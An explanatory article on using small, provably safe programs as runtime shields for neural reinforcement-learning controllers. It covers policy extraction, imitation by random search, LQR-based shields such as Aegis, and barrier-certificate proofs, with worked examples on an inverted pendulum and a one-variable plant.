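# Verified programs as runtime shields for neural reinforcement learning policies

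## Neural controllers, plant models and what a shield does

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system and acts on it to keep it behaving as its designers want. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots are controllers. Engineers call the controlled system, such as a room, a car or an aircraft, the plant. At any moment the plant is in some state, a list of numbers that together determine how it can change next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough. Based on the state, the controller applies an action, such as a force or a steering angle. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

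Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. A training algorithm runs a policy, usually in simulation, and adds up a numerical reward for each step (for example, high for staying on the road and low for leaving it). It then adjusts the policy to increase the total. The policy is often a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights, and is then called a neural policy. Neural policies can control difficult systems well, but engineers cannot relate the weights to what the designer wanted or tell from them whether some unusual state will lead to a dangerous action.

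A shield is a component between the network and the plant. It checks each action the network proposes and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. A verified-program shield takes its replacements from a short program that imitates the network and has been proved safe.

### The inverted pendulum

A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a pivot that falls unless something keeps correcting it. Balancing a Segway is much the same problem. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses the pendulum to introduce its method, which later papers call VRL. The pendulum's state consists of its angle from upright, η, and its angular velocity, ω. The action a is one number that gives the strength and direction of a push.

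A plant model is a set of equations, written f(s, a), that give the rate of change of the state s under an action a. The pendulum's angle changes at the rate ω, its angular velocity. Gravity changes ω by pulling a leaning rod further over, and the action can push the rod back. Zhu and colleagues derive the equations from standard mechanics and replace non-polynomial terms with polynomial approximations, because efficient solvers exist for polynomial problems.

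Digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold the action constant in between. Euler's method turns the equations into a rule for one such interval, of length t:

next s = s + f(s, a) × t

Euler's method assumes that the rate of change at the start of a time step holds for the whole step. The 2019 experiments used a step of 0.01 seconds, so a pendulum that leans 10 degrees and swings outward at 20 degrees per second would lean 10.2 degrees one step later in the model. The approximation can be poor when f is highly nonlinear, and more precise methods exist. A proof about the discrete-time model applies to the real pendulum only to the extent that the model matches it.

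The safety specification consists of a set of initial states, in which a run may begin, and a set of unsafe states, which the system must never enter. In this example, the initial states are those with the angle η between −20 and 20 degrees and the angular velocity ω between −20 and 20 degrees per second. A state is unsafe if η reaches 90 degrees or ω reaches 90 degrees per second in either direction. A pendulum that swings too fast therefore counts as unsafe even while it is upright.

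The policy and the plant form a closed loop. The action changes the state and the new state determines the next action, so the initial state determines the whole run. A policy is safe if no run from any initial state enters an unsafe state, however long the run continues.

### A plant with one variable

A smaller plant makes these ideas easy to check by hand. Its state is a single number s, its time step is 0.1, and its rule is

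next s = s + 0.1(s + a)

Runs start with s between −1 and 1, and s is unsafe below −2 or above 2. If the controller does nothing, s grows by a tenth at every step. The table gives the closed loop for four policies and the step at which a run starting at s = 1 first passes 2.

| Policy | Closed loop | First step beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | next s = 1.1s | 8 |
| a = −0.9s | next s = 1.01s | 70 |
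| a = −0.999s | next s = 1.0001s | 6,932 |
| a = −2s | next s = 0.9s | never |

The policy a = −2s is safe. Each step multiplies s by 0.9, so a state between −1 and 1 always leads to another state in that interval. All the initial states lie in the interval and no unsafe state does, so a run of any length is safe.

### Why passing tests is not enough

Zhu and colleagues tested their controllers in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each (fifty seconds of simulated time). The policy a = −0.999s would pass tests on that scale without a failure. After 5,000 steps from s = 1, the state has drifted only to about 1.65, and it leaves the safe range nearly 2,000 steps later. Longer tests would catch this policy but miss one that drifts more slowly. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since it also estimates rewards from finite runs.

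Tests also can't cover every starting state. The pendulum can start from infinitely many combinations of angle and velocity, so a network can behave well in a thousand test runs and still behave badly in a narrow region between the sampled points.

A proof would close both gaps, and by 2018 computer scientists had tools that prove facts about neural networks. Reluplex solves systems of linear constraints for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. AI2 passes a whole region of inputs through the network at once to bound the possible outputs. Zhu and colleagues found these verifiers ineffective for a neural controller that runs without a time limit on a plant with complex dynamics. The main trouble is that such tools work in open loop. They prove that inputs from one region give outputs in another, without accounting for the plant. For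 example, a verifier might prove that a controller for the one-variable plant always pushes against the state, with a negative action when s is positive and a positive action when s is negative. The policy a = −0.999s has this property but is unsafe.

Closed-loop verification has advanced a good deal since. Current tools pass a set of possible states through the controller and plant together, step by step, and check that the set never includes an unsafe state. A standard benchmark suite has eight problems whose specifications actually hold, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) certified six of them over horizons of 20 to 50 steps. Approximation errors accumulate with each step, but the result holds for all time if the set of possible states stops growing. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) certified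 cruise controllers this way after repairing them, though these were of a special type that divides the state space into cells and takes one fixed action in each. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, therefore goes too far in treating unlimited horizons as out of reach for all tools of this type. Another method is to check a safety condition on the network and plant directly, over a whole region of states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with a modern network verifier.

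A failed verification can still be hard to interpret. A car controller tested by Kresse and colleagues behaved safely in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three time steps. Either the samples had missed a rare failure or the verifier's approximations were too coarse.

### Replacing the network

In 2018 two groups avoided the problem by training a network, extracting a simpler policy from it, and proving properties of that policy.

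*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts decision trees from neural networks. A decision tree chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the state. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, records the network's action in many states and fits a tree to these examples. It gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, and this produced trees about a tenth the size of those from plain imitation. On the video game Pong, with ball and paddle positions as the state, a tree of 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score.

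The trees were also much easier to analyse. Bastani and colleagues asked how far a Pong state can shift before the chosen action changes. Answering this for the tree took under three seconds per state. For a neural policy, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth. The analysis was open-loop, with no plant involved.

A plant model made it possible to prove more. In a simplified Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, the proof attempt revealed a flaw in the extracted tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. After one node was added, the tree was then proved never to lose, however long the game lasts. For a cart that balances a pole, the proof covered only the first ten time steps and relied on a linear approximation of the plant.

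Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted short programs instead. A person supplies a sketch, which is a program template with unknown numbers left open, and a search fills it in so that the program's actions stay close to the network's. In their main test, a car-racing simulator, the sketch let a program switch between standard feedback formulas, each computing an action from the current error, its running sum and its latest change. Verma and colleagues judged their network too large for the verifiers of the day. It had three layers of 600 neurons, while the published tests of Reluplex had used layers of at most 300.

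The programs drove more smoothly than the network and finished races on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed, but they were slower. On the easier training track the program took 61.56 seconds a lap against the network's 54.27, and on the harder one 2 minutes 39 seconds against 1 minute 50. Verma and colleagues proved only modest properties of the programs. One result bounds how sharply the acceleration command can change when the engine-speed readings are nearly steady. None shows that the car stays on the track, because proving that would require a model of the car.

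In both projects the extracted policy replaces the network, so any loss of performance is permanent. Shielding instead keeps the learner and adds a separate component to restrict or correct its actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues did this for systems with finitely many states and actions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at a conference in 2018).

### Keeping the network and adding a guard

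Zhu and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2019. They extract a program from the network, as in the 2018 work on policy extraction, but require a proof that the program is safe and then use it as a shield. Their method has four steps.

1. Imitate. A search fills in a program sketch so that the program's actions resemble the network's on simulated runs, with a heavy penalty for entering unsafe states. For the pendulum the sketch is a weighted sum of angle and angular velocity, with just two numbers to find. The network in their pendulum benchmark has two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, which comes to roughly 49,000 weights.
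2. Prove. A solver looks for an inductive invariant of the program and plant together: a set that contains all the initial states and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves. The interval from −1 to 1 played this part for the one-variable plant. For harder plants the proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the invariant from the unsafe states.
3. Split if needed. If the solver cannot prove one program safe from every initial state, the method tries a smaller region of starting states, and then finds further programs for the states still uncovered. The finished program chooses among them with if-then conditions.
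4. Override. At runtime the network controls the plant as long as its actions keep the state inside the invariant, and the program acts whenever the network's next action would take the state outside.

Such a simple program can be enough because it only has to keep the system safe and can leave good performance to the network. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier robotics experiments in which a linear policy could make a robot stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. Such a policy would be a poor replacement for a walking network, but it might still work as a shield. Zhu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and experiments are needed to show how far it holds for complicated plants.

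The proof in step 2 is about the program and does not transfer to the network, because the network can act in ways that its imitation does not capture. The imitation can also have flaws that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues found a flaw in their Pong tree that was absent from the original network, but they had no way to know whether the network had flaws of its own, since a proof about even a close imitation cannot establish that.

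A shield keeps the system safe only while its runtime check is running. Suppose the shield for the one-variable plant uses the program a = −2s and the interval from −1 to 1, and the network has learned the drifting policy a = −0.999s. Each time the state is about to pass 1, the shield intervenes by replacing the network's action with the program's, which moves the state back to about 0.9. The state then drifts for roughly a thousand steps before the next intervention, and it never reaches 2. The shield does not change the network, so if an operator switches the shield off, a run that starts from s = 1 enters the unsafe region at step 6,932, as before.

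## Imitating a neural policy with a short program

A program that guards a network must be simple enough for a solver to prove safe, yet capable enough to control the plant whenever it intervenes. The 2019 framework fixes the program's form in advance to keep it simple, then fills in the details by imitating the neural policy. Later researchers have disputed whether imitation is the best way to do this.

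### Program sketches

Zhu and colleagues write their programs in a very small language. Its whole grammar fits in three rules:

- An expression E is a number, a state variable, or a sum or product of other expressions.
- A condition has the form E ≤ 0.
- A program either returns the value of an expression as the action, or tests a condition, returns one expression if the condition holds and otherwise continues with another program.

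Every action and test in this language comes from a polynomial, because expressions are sums and products of numbers and variables. For the one-variable plant, "return −2s" is a program, and so is "if s² − 1 ≤ 0 return −2s, else return −3s". The language has no loops, division or memory of earlier states. These limits help with the later proof, which relies on solvers for polynomial problems.

A program sketch is a program in this language with some of its numbers left unknown. Every experiment in the 2019 paper uses the same linear sketch:

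return θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θₙ₊₁

Here x₁ to xₙ are the state variables and the θs are the unknowns. For the pendulum, the sketch simplifies to θ₁η + θ₂ω. The largest benchmark has 18 state variables, so its sketch has 19 unknowns for each action variable.

The user supplies the trained network, the plant model, the safety specification and the sketch. The search finds values for the θs using only the network's outputs for given states, so the user does not need access to its weights. The algorithm itself adds the if-then conditions when it cannot prove one formula safe everywhere.

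Choosing a sketch can take some knowledge of the plant, and a bad choice is hard to detect. If the method finds no provable program even for a tiny region around one starting state, the sketch may be too weak, or the network may be unsafe from that state. No form of program seems to be best in general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also fitted small programs to expert networks by imitation, and found that no class of policy offered the best trade-off between interpretability and performance across tasks. They studied readability rather than proof, but a user choosing a sketch faces much the same problem.

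### The imitation objective

Ideally the method would pick, among all the programs in the sketch that are provably safe, the one closest to the network. In practice Zhu and colleagues search for a program that scores well on simulated runs and then try to prove it safe. The score of a run adds up one term for every state the run passes through:

- if the state is safe, minus the distance between the program's action and the network's action in that state;
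- if the state is unsafe, minus MAX, a large constant.

The best possible score is zero, for a program that agrees with the network at every step and never enters an unsafe state.

The algorithm runs the program rather than the network, and at each state it compares the program's action with the one the network would have taken. It uses the program's runs because a program that differs slightly from the network soon reaches states that the network would not have reached. The program has to cope with those states, and comparisons on the network's own runs would not cover them.

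The distance and the penalty can conflict when the network leads the system into unsafe states, because a program cannot then copy it closely and stay safe. This happened on the 18-variable benchmark, an oscillator with a filter, whose network broke the safety limit in 371 of 1,000 runs. The penalty outweighed the distance, so the resulting program resembled the network less. On this benchmark, 74% of the shield's interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest to this difference between the program and the network.

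### The random search

A small change in one θ alters every later state of the run, so the θs affect the score in a complicated way. Zhu and colleagues therefore adapt a simple search from *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), which used it to train policies directly.

1. Set every θ to zero, so that the first program does nothing.
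2. Draw a random vector δ with one normally distributed number for each unknown.
3. Form two programs, one with parameters θ + νδ and one with θ − νδ, where ν is a small positive number.
4. Run both programs in the plant model and compute their scores, d₊ and d₋.
5. Replace θ by θ + α × (d₊ − d₋)/ν × δ, where the learning rate α sets the size of the step.
6. Repeat from step 2 until θ settles.

If the program with θ + νδ scores better, the parameters move in the direction of δ, and otherwise they move the opposite way. A larger gap between the scores gives a longer step. With many parameters, one draw of δ shows only which way is better along a single line, but the average step over many draws follows the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest (strictly, the gradient of a slightly smoothed score). The search never differentiates the network or the program. It can still stop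 at a program that is only locally optimal.

### One update by hand

The one-variable plant, where next s = s + 0.1(s + a), illustrates an update. Suppose the network has learned the safe policy a = −2s and the sketch is a = θs, where θ is the only unknown. Suppose also that θ starts at 0, ν = 0.1, α = 0.1, and the draw is δ = −1. The two programs then have θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1. The table gives three states for each program, starting from s = 1.

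| | θ + νδ = −0.1 | θ − νδ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | next s = 1.09s | next s = 1.11s |
| States | 1, 1.09, 1.188 | 1, 1.11, 1.232 |
| Distance from the network's action | 1.9, 2.071, 2.257 | 2.1, 2.331, 2.587 |
| Score | −6.228 | −7.018 |

The program with θ = −0.1 scores better by 0.790. Dividing by ν gives 7.90, and multiplying by δ and α gives a step of −0.79. This moves θ from 0 to −0.79, towards the network's −2. Drawing δ = 1 instead would have swapped the two columns and produced the same step.

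Two more updates with draws of the same size take θ to −1.48 and then to −2.08. Any θ between −21 and −1 keeps this plant from drifting outward, so the program is already safe at −1.48, although it still copies the network poorly. The next update overshoots and brings θ back to −1.66. Because the distance is an absolute difference, the pull toward the network's policy is nearly as strong close to the target as far from it, so the search needs a smaller learning rate to settle.

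The safety penalty makes the size of the updates to θ much harder to control. Suppose the runs cover nine states instead of three and MAX is 1,000. The program with θ = 0.1 passes 2 at the seventh step and collects two penalties. The program with θ = −0.1 reaches only 1.99 by the end and collects none. The scores now differ by almost 2,000, so the same formula would move θ to about −2,000, and the state would then jump far outside the safe range in a single step.

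Mania and colleagues met a similar problem when they trained a simulated humanoid to walk. Once the robot walks well, a small change to the policy's parameters can make it fall early and lose most of its reward. They therefore divide each step by the standard deviation of the scores collected for it. Without this division, the steps after 300 updates would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. Zhu and colleagues' published pseudocode has no such division, so the balance depends on the choice of α and MAX.

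### The pendulum program

For the pendulum with limits of 90 degrees and 90 degrees per second, the search found

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

A person can read this program. If the pendulum leans to the positive side and is swinging further that way, both terms are negative and the program pushes hard in the opposite direction. One degree of lean affects the push about as much as two degrees per second of swing. A pendulum that leans 10 degrees but is swinging back at about 20.5 degrees per second gets almost no push.

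A tighter limit makes the task harder. With an angle limit of 23 degrees, the method needed three such formulas, joined by conditions on the state.

### Why copy a network at all

A search that fits a program's two numbers to a network could instead fit them directly to a reward. Zhu and colleagues tried this for a linear program that had to keep the pendulum from falling while keeping its action strictly between −1 and 1, as might be necessary on a device with little power. They used both standard reinforcement learning and random search, but after many attempts with different learning rates and rewards, they had no program that met this requirement. They then trained a neural network, which these algorithms handle much better, and imitated it. This quickly produced a linear program that kept within the limit.

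The sketch was expressive enough, since imitation found a solution inside it, but the direct search lacked guidance. The one-variable plant shows how a network can provide it. Suppose the score counted only unsafe states. Over three steps, the programs with θ = −0.1 and θ = 0.1 both stay safe and get the same score, so the update is zero. Comparing the programs with the network distinguishes them. A reward for staying near zero would also distinguish them, however, and Zhu and colleagues did tune their rewards. They attributed the direct search's failure to overfitting.

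This is one experiment on one small plant, and the paper does not report how many attempts failed or how close they came. Other evidence suggests that direct training can work well. Mania and colleagues used their improved random search to train linear policies, without a neural network, on a standard set of simulated robots. Their best policies for the humanoid earned an average reward of over 11,500, the highest published at the time. With 48 processors, a quarter of the 100 training runs reached a good score within 13 minutes and half within 21 minutes. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random numbers, and many runs produced poor policies.

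A program that earns a high reward may still not be provably safe. Zhu and colleagues report that the single linear controllers this approach learns were not enough to guarantee safety on their benchmarks, which often needed several linear formulas for different parts of the state space. He Zhu later co-wrote *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022), which learns programs directly from the task, without a neural network to imitate, and criticises earlier methods for searching greedily through possible program structures. The paper aims for programs that perform well and that people can read. It weakens the claim that a search needs a network, but it does not address proofs of safety.

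The case for imitation also depends on a simple program being enough. Zhu and colleagues' example of a robot that could stand up but not walk efficiently comes from *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017). The robot was a simulated two-legged walker that began some runs lying on the ground. The linear policy did make it move forward, but a policy with 500 sine-shaped features of the state produced the best gait, ahead of the neural network.

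The rest of that paper makes the contrast look smaller. On the standard versions of the tasks, linear policies came close to published results for neural networks, scoring 6,440 against 6,482 on the humanoid and 4,607 against 5,007 on a four-legged robot. On a swimming robot, the linear policy scored 366 and the network 131. So a linear policy can sometimes perform the task by itself, which supports the use of simple programs but also reduces the need for a network. But Rajeswaran and colleagues found that walkers trained in the usual way fell after small pushes and could not get up. Standing up in simulation is also a much weaker achievement than staying within limits from every initial state. The better evidence for the premise is that linear formulas, sometimes several per plant, were enough for a proof on all fifteen benchmarks of the 2019 paper.

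Zhu and colleagues also expect a program that resembles the network to interrupt it less often. The connection is indirect, because their shield checks the predicted next state rather than comparing the two actions. A similar program tends to keep the plant in the same region as the network does, so the program's provably safe region is more likely to include the states the network tends to reach.

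### When the network has other goals

Imitation assumes that the network's behaviour is worth copying. Most of the networks in the 2019 experiments had to bring a system to rest at a target and keep it there, which is close to keeping it safe. A network trained for a different task may be less suitable to imitate.

Xiong and Jagannathan, who had both worked on the 2019 framework, tested this in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained networks for the pendulum with two different rewards. One only penalised leaving the safe range, an angle of less than 90 degrees either way. The other added a bonus whenever the angular velocity exceeded 0.1 in either direction, so that the pendulum would keep moving. They fitted 50 linear controllers to the networks from each setting and checked them with the 2019 verification tool. The tool proved 35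 of the 50 safe when the reward covered only safety, and none when it included the movement bonus.

The result makes sense because the pendulum behaves almost like a linear system near the upright position. A linear controller there either brings it to rest or lets its swings grow, except at an exact balance between the two. Imitating a network that has learned to keep the pendulum moving therefore leads away from controllers that bring it to rest, which are the easiest to prove safe.

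The experiment covers one plant and one extra goal, and it tests only single linear controllers. The full 2019 method could have divided the initial states among several programs, so it might have succeeded even where none of the 50 imitations passed. But even when the reward covered only safety, 15 of the 50 imitations did not pass. Xiong and Jagannathan conclude that imitation works well only when the network's objective agrees with the safety objective.

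A network can also be a poor model to imitate without having any extra goals. Suppose the network for the one-variable plant has learned the drifting policy a = −0.999s. No run of 5,000 steps triggers the penalty, so the best-scoring program is θ = −0.999, which copies the flaw exactly. Longer runs would help only a little, since the search would move θ just far enough to postpone the crossing until after the run ends. The proof step would reject such a program, but that would leave the network without a shield.

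### Starting from a linear-quadratic regulator

Xiong and Jagannathan avoid the problem by taking their controllers from classical control theory. A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the best linear controller for a linear plant under a particular cost. For one state variable and one action, the cost of a run is the sum over all steps of

q s² + r a²

q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and r sets the penalty for strong actions. With more variables, q and r become matrices, usually written Q and R. For a linear plant, the controller with the lowest total penalty always has the form a = −Ks, and a standard equation gives K without simulated runs or a neural network.

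For the one-variable plant with q = r = 1, the solution is a = −2.26s, which multiplies the state by 0.874 at each step. Raising the action penalty r to 100 gives a weaker controller, a = −1.91s, which still shrinks the state by about 9% a step. Under mild conditions, an LQR controller drives a linear plant towards its target, so it is a natural starting point for a safety program.

However, the cost function does not account for the unsafe states. With two variables, a controller can return the plant to its target but let it exceed a limit on the way. Zhu and colleagues had rejected LQR because its controllers regularly broke safety constraints in their experiments. Any method that starts from LQR therefore needs a way to correct the result.

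Xiong and Jagannathan generate many LQR controllers by randomly changing the cost matrices and the plant model, then search for a sequence of them that they can verify. In their experiments, a new controller could take over every 100 steps. In one example, a drone flies in wind, and gusts from different directions call for different controllers. The verification covers a fixed number of steps, 500 or 1,000 in the main experiments, unless the search finds a set of states that the system never leaves.

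The shield synthesizer Aegis corrects a single controller instead. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) argue that a neural policy has no safety guarantee, so a program that copies it could learn unsafe behaviour. Aegis fills in a linear sketch that has no constant term.

1. Approximate the plant by a linear model, using small changes to the state and action to measure how the plant responds.
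2. Compute an LQR controller for this model from cost matrices that the user supplies.
3. Find the initial states from which the controller keeps the model safe forever. The initial states outside this set are the counterexamples.
4. Run the controller from each counterexample, with its coefficients shifted slightly up and slightly down. Score both versions by the reward used to train the network, minus the change in the action, and move the coefficients towards the better one.
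5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no counterexamples remain.

The fourth step closely resembles the random search of the 2019 framework, with the training reward in place of the distance to the network. For the pendulum with limits of 30 degrees and 30 degrees per second, LQR gave the coefficients −1.9018 for the angle and 0.9998 for the angular velocity. The starting state with 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second was a counterexample. Refinement changed the coefficients to −1.9126 and 0.9889, a shift of about one hundredth in each. (In the model that Shi and colleagues print, the action changes the angle directly, so these numbers are not comparable with −12.05 and −5.87.)

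These small corrections improve safety. Shi and colleagues tested a version of Aegis that skipped the refinement and used the LQR controller unchanged. Across eight control systems, an average of 43 out of 1,000 runs entered unsafe states, compared with 79 for the unshielded networks and none for the full method. This agrees with the earlier observation that LQR alone is not safe enough.

### What each choice gains and loses

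Starting from LQR makes the program independent of the network, so a network trained toward odd goals cannot make it worse. Network size also has less effect on how long the shield takes to build. Shi and colleagues found that as networks grew, the build time rose sharply for the 2019 framework but stayed fairly steady for Aegis. They suspect that the 2019 framework's constraint solving becomes harder, but its constraints describe only the program and the plant. A likelier cause is the imitation, which has to compute the network's action at every state of every simulated run. Zhu and colleagues report that these queries took most of the time on their simpler benchmarks.

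However, Aegis makes a stronger assumption about the plant. It proves its program safe for a linear approximation, whereas the 2019 search can simulate any plant model and its proof can handle polynomial ones. Users must also choose the cost matrices, and Shi and colleagues leave how to choose them outside the scope of their paper.

Aegis does not fully avoid the problem of conflicting goals either. Its refinement step maximises the training reward, on the assumption that this reward favours safe states. If the reward function also rewards movement, as in Xiong and Jagannathan's experiment, refinement would push the program in the same wrong direction as imitating a network would. Starting from LQR should limit this effect, since the coefficients begin close to a controller that settles.

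No experiment so far isolates the effect of imitation in Aegis. Removing the refinement step shows that LQR needs correction, but not that the reward corrects it better than the network would. The comparison with the 2019 framework changes the starting point, the proof method and the runtime check at once. The two methods find different programs for similar tasks. For a quadcopter with tilt η and angular velocity ω, the imitated program returned −0.12η − 0.97ω and Aegis returned −0.48η − 1.29ω, which responds four times as strongly to tilt.

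Dropping imitation creates another problem for Aegis, whose shield overrides the network whenever its action differs from the program's by more than a threshold. A program that was never fitted to the network may often differ from it even in harmless situations, so the threshold has to be large enough to tolerate these differences but small enough to block unsafe actions.

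## Proving the program safe with an inductive invariant

A run can last forever, so checking its steps one at a time cannot prove it safe. The 2019 framework and Aegis instead find a set of states that the system never leaves while the program is in control.

### The three conditions

An inductive invariant of a program and its plant is a set of states with three properties:

- it contains every initial state;
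- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in the set, one time step under the program leads to another state in the set.

A finite proof can cover runs of any length because the last property concerns only a single step.

An invariant usually excludes some states that are not themselves unsafe. Suppose the pendulum has limits of 90 degrees and 90 degrees per second, and that it leans 89.5 degrees and swings outward at 60 degrees per second. This state is within both limits, but after one step of 0.01 seconds the angle is 90.1 degrees, whatever the program does. In the model, a push changes the velocity one step before it changes the angle, so the program cannot prevent the violation and no invariant can contain the starting state.

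An invariant is usually larger than the set of reachable states, those that some run from an initial state visits. If the program is safe, the reachable states form the smallest invariant, but for most plants nobody can compute them exactly. The largest invariant consists of all states from which the program keeps the system safe forever. For the one-variable plant with the program a = −2s, the smallest invariant is the interval from −1 to 1 and the largest is the interval from −2 to 2.

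Zhu and colleagues plotted the invariant they found for the pendulum with 90-degree limits, and it fills only part of the square that the limits allow. They presume that the pendulum could become unsafe from the states in the rest of the square. That is true of states like the one above, but others may be safe, because a solver returns one invariant, which need not be the largest. The small invariant caused no problems here, since the network never tried to leave it in simulation.

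### Barrier certificates

Most invariants contain infinitely many states, so a proof needs a compact description of them. A barrier certificate is a function E that assigns a number to each state, and the invariant is the set of states where E is zero or less. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, developed the method for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a controller turning on. The 2019 framework adapts it to discrete time steps, with these conditions:

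- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s;
- E(next s) ≤ E(s) for every state s, where next s is the state that follows s under the program.

The function E is at most zero at every initial state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs. A run that starts at an initial state therefore never reaches an unsafe one. The proof does not require simulating the system or computing which states it reaches.

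### The proof by hand

In the closed loop of the one-variable plant and the program a = −2s, the next state is 0.9s. We use E(s) = s² − c, where c is a constant to be chosen.

- Unsafe states have s² greater than 4, so E is positive on all of them if c is at most 4. A larger c would make E negative just beyond s = 2.
- Initial states have s² of at most 1, so E is at most zero on all of them if c is at least 1. A smaller c would fail at s = 1.
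- In one step E changes by 0.81s² − s² = −0.19s², which is never positive. The value of c cancels out.

Every c from 1 to 4 therefore gives a valid proof, and the invariant is the interval from −√c to √c.

The choice of c matters once the proof becomes part of a shield. Suppose the network's policy is to hold the state at 1.5 with the constant action −1.5. With c = 1, the shield keeps the state from going above 1, so it never reaches 1.5. With c = 4, the invariant includes every safe state, so the shield does not override the network. The most permissive choice is c = 4, but the 2019 framework searches for any certificate that meets the conditions, and c = 1 meets them too.

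The same calculation shows that s² grows at every step under the drifting program a = −0.999s, so the never-increasing condition fails for every c.

### Turning a template into a solver problem

For a real plant, E is too hard to guess, so the user chooses a polynomial template and leaves its coefficients unknown. The template usually includes every product of the state variables up to some degree. For the pendulum and degree 4, it has 15 terms, starting with c₀η⁴ + c₁η³ω + c₂η²ω². Although the template is nonlinear in the state, it is linear in the coefficients, because each coefficient only multiplies a known term.

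Each condition on E requires some polynomial to be nonnegative over a region of states. Testing this exactly is very hard for large polynomials. It is much easier to test whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, which is a stricter property. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)², so it cannot be negative. Every sum of squares corresponds to a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and matching that matrix to the polynomial's coefficients gives linear equations. A solver for semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, can search for the matrix and the unknown coefficients together.

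The unsafe-state and initial-state conditions apply only in certain regions, so the solver also looks for multipliers. Suppose the unsafe states are those where g(s) ≥ 0. The solver looks for a sum of squares σ such that

E(s) − ε − σ(s) g(s)

is itself a sum of squares, where ε is a small positive number. In an unsafe state σ(s) g(s) is at least zero, so E(s) must be at least ε. In the one-variable example, σ = 1 is enough for both regions:

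- Unsafe states, where s² − 4 ≥ 0: (s² − c) − ε − (s² − 4) = 4 − c − ε.
- Initial states, where 1 − s² ≥ 0: −(s² − c) − (1 − s²) = c − 1.
- Never increasing: E(s) − E(0.9s) = 0.19s², which is the square of about 0.436s.

The expressions 4 − c − ε and c − 1 are constants, and a constant is a sum of squares if it is not negative. The solver can therefore choose any c from 1 to 4 − ε. It cannot choose c = 4, because E would then be barely above zero just past s = 2.

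Solvers work with rounded numbers. If a solver returned c = 0.9999999 here, E would be slightly positive at s = 1 and the proof would be invalid. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) deals with such errors by checking the solver's answer symbolically. Zhu and colleagues report an exact check, using the solver Z3, that their invariants together cover all the initial states, but this check does not test whether each invariant is valid.

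### Why a failed search does not show the program unsafe

The template may be too simple. Shi and colleagues tried the 2019 framework with a degree-1 template and found no shield that guaranteed safety. Such a template cannot work for a plant such as the pendulum, whose angle has a limit on both sides, because a linear function that is positive at −30 degrees and at 30 degrees is also positive at every angle in between, including the initial ones, where it must not be positive.

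An invariant of degree 2 gives a rounded region, which fits badly around a square of initial states. If the initial states reach 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second, the smallest circle around them reaches 28.3 on each axis. The degree 4 curve, η⁴ + ω⁴ = constant, has flatter sides and reaches 23.8, and the degree 8 curve reaches 21.8. Zhu and colleagues tested three degrees on three plants, with a limit of two hours. The table gives the verification time and the number of unknown coefficients.

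| Plant | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2 variables) | no proof, 6 unknowns | 22.6 s, 15 unknowns | 23.6 s, 45 unknowns |
| Self-driving car (4 variables) | no proof, 15 unknowns | 24 s, 70 unknowns | 25.1 s, 495 unknowns |
| Platoon of 8 cars (16 variables) | 172.9 s, 153 unknowns | 540.2 s, 4,845 unknowns | no proof, 735,471 unknowns |

A problem with 6 or 15 unknowns is tiny, so the degree-2 searches most likely ran out of time because no suitable region of that shape existed. The degree-8 search for the platoon probably failed because the problem was too big. The degree also affects how often the finished shield intervenes and how long each check takes.

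The never-increasing condition can also be too strict. Suppose the program for the one-variable plant is a = −6s + s³, so that next s = 0.5s + 0.1s³. From any state between −2 and 2, the next state is at most 0.9 times as large, so the program is safe. But a run that started at 3 would go to 4.2, then to 9.5, and keep growing. A polynomial that is positive on all the unsafe states and at most zero on the initial ones must also grow without limit as s does, so E would rise along that run and break the condition. No polynomial of any degree can therefore satisfy all three conditions, even though no run from an initial state comes near 3. If the never-increasing condition applies only to states within the limits, E(s) = s² − 4 satisfies all three.

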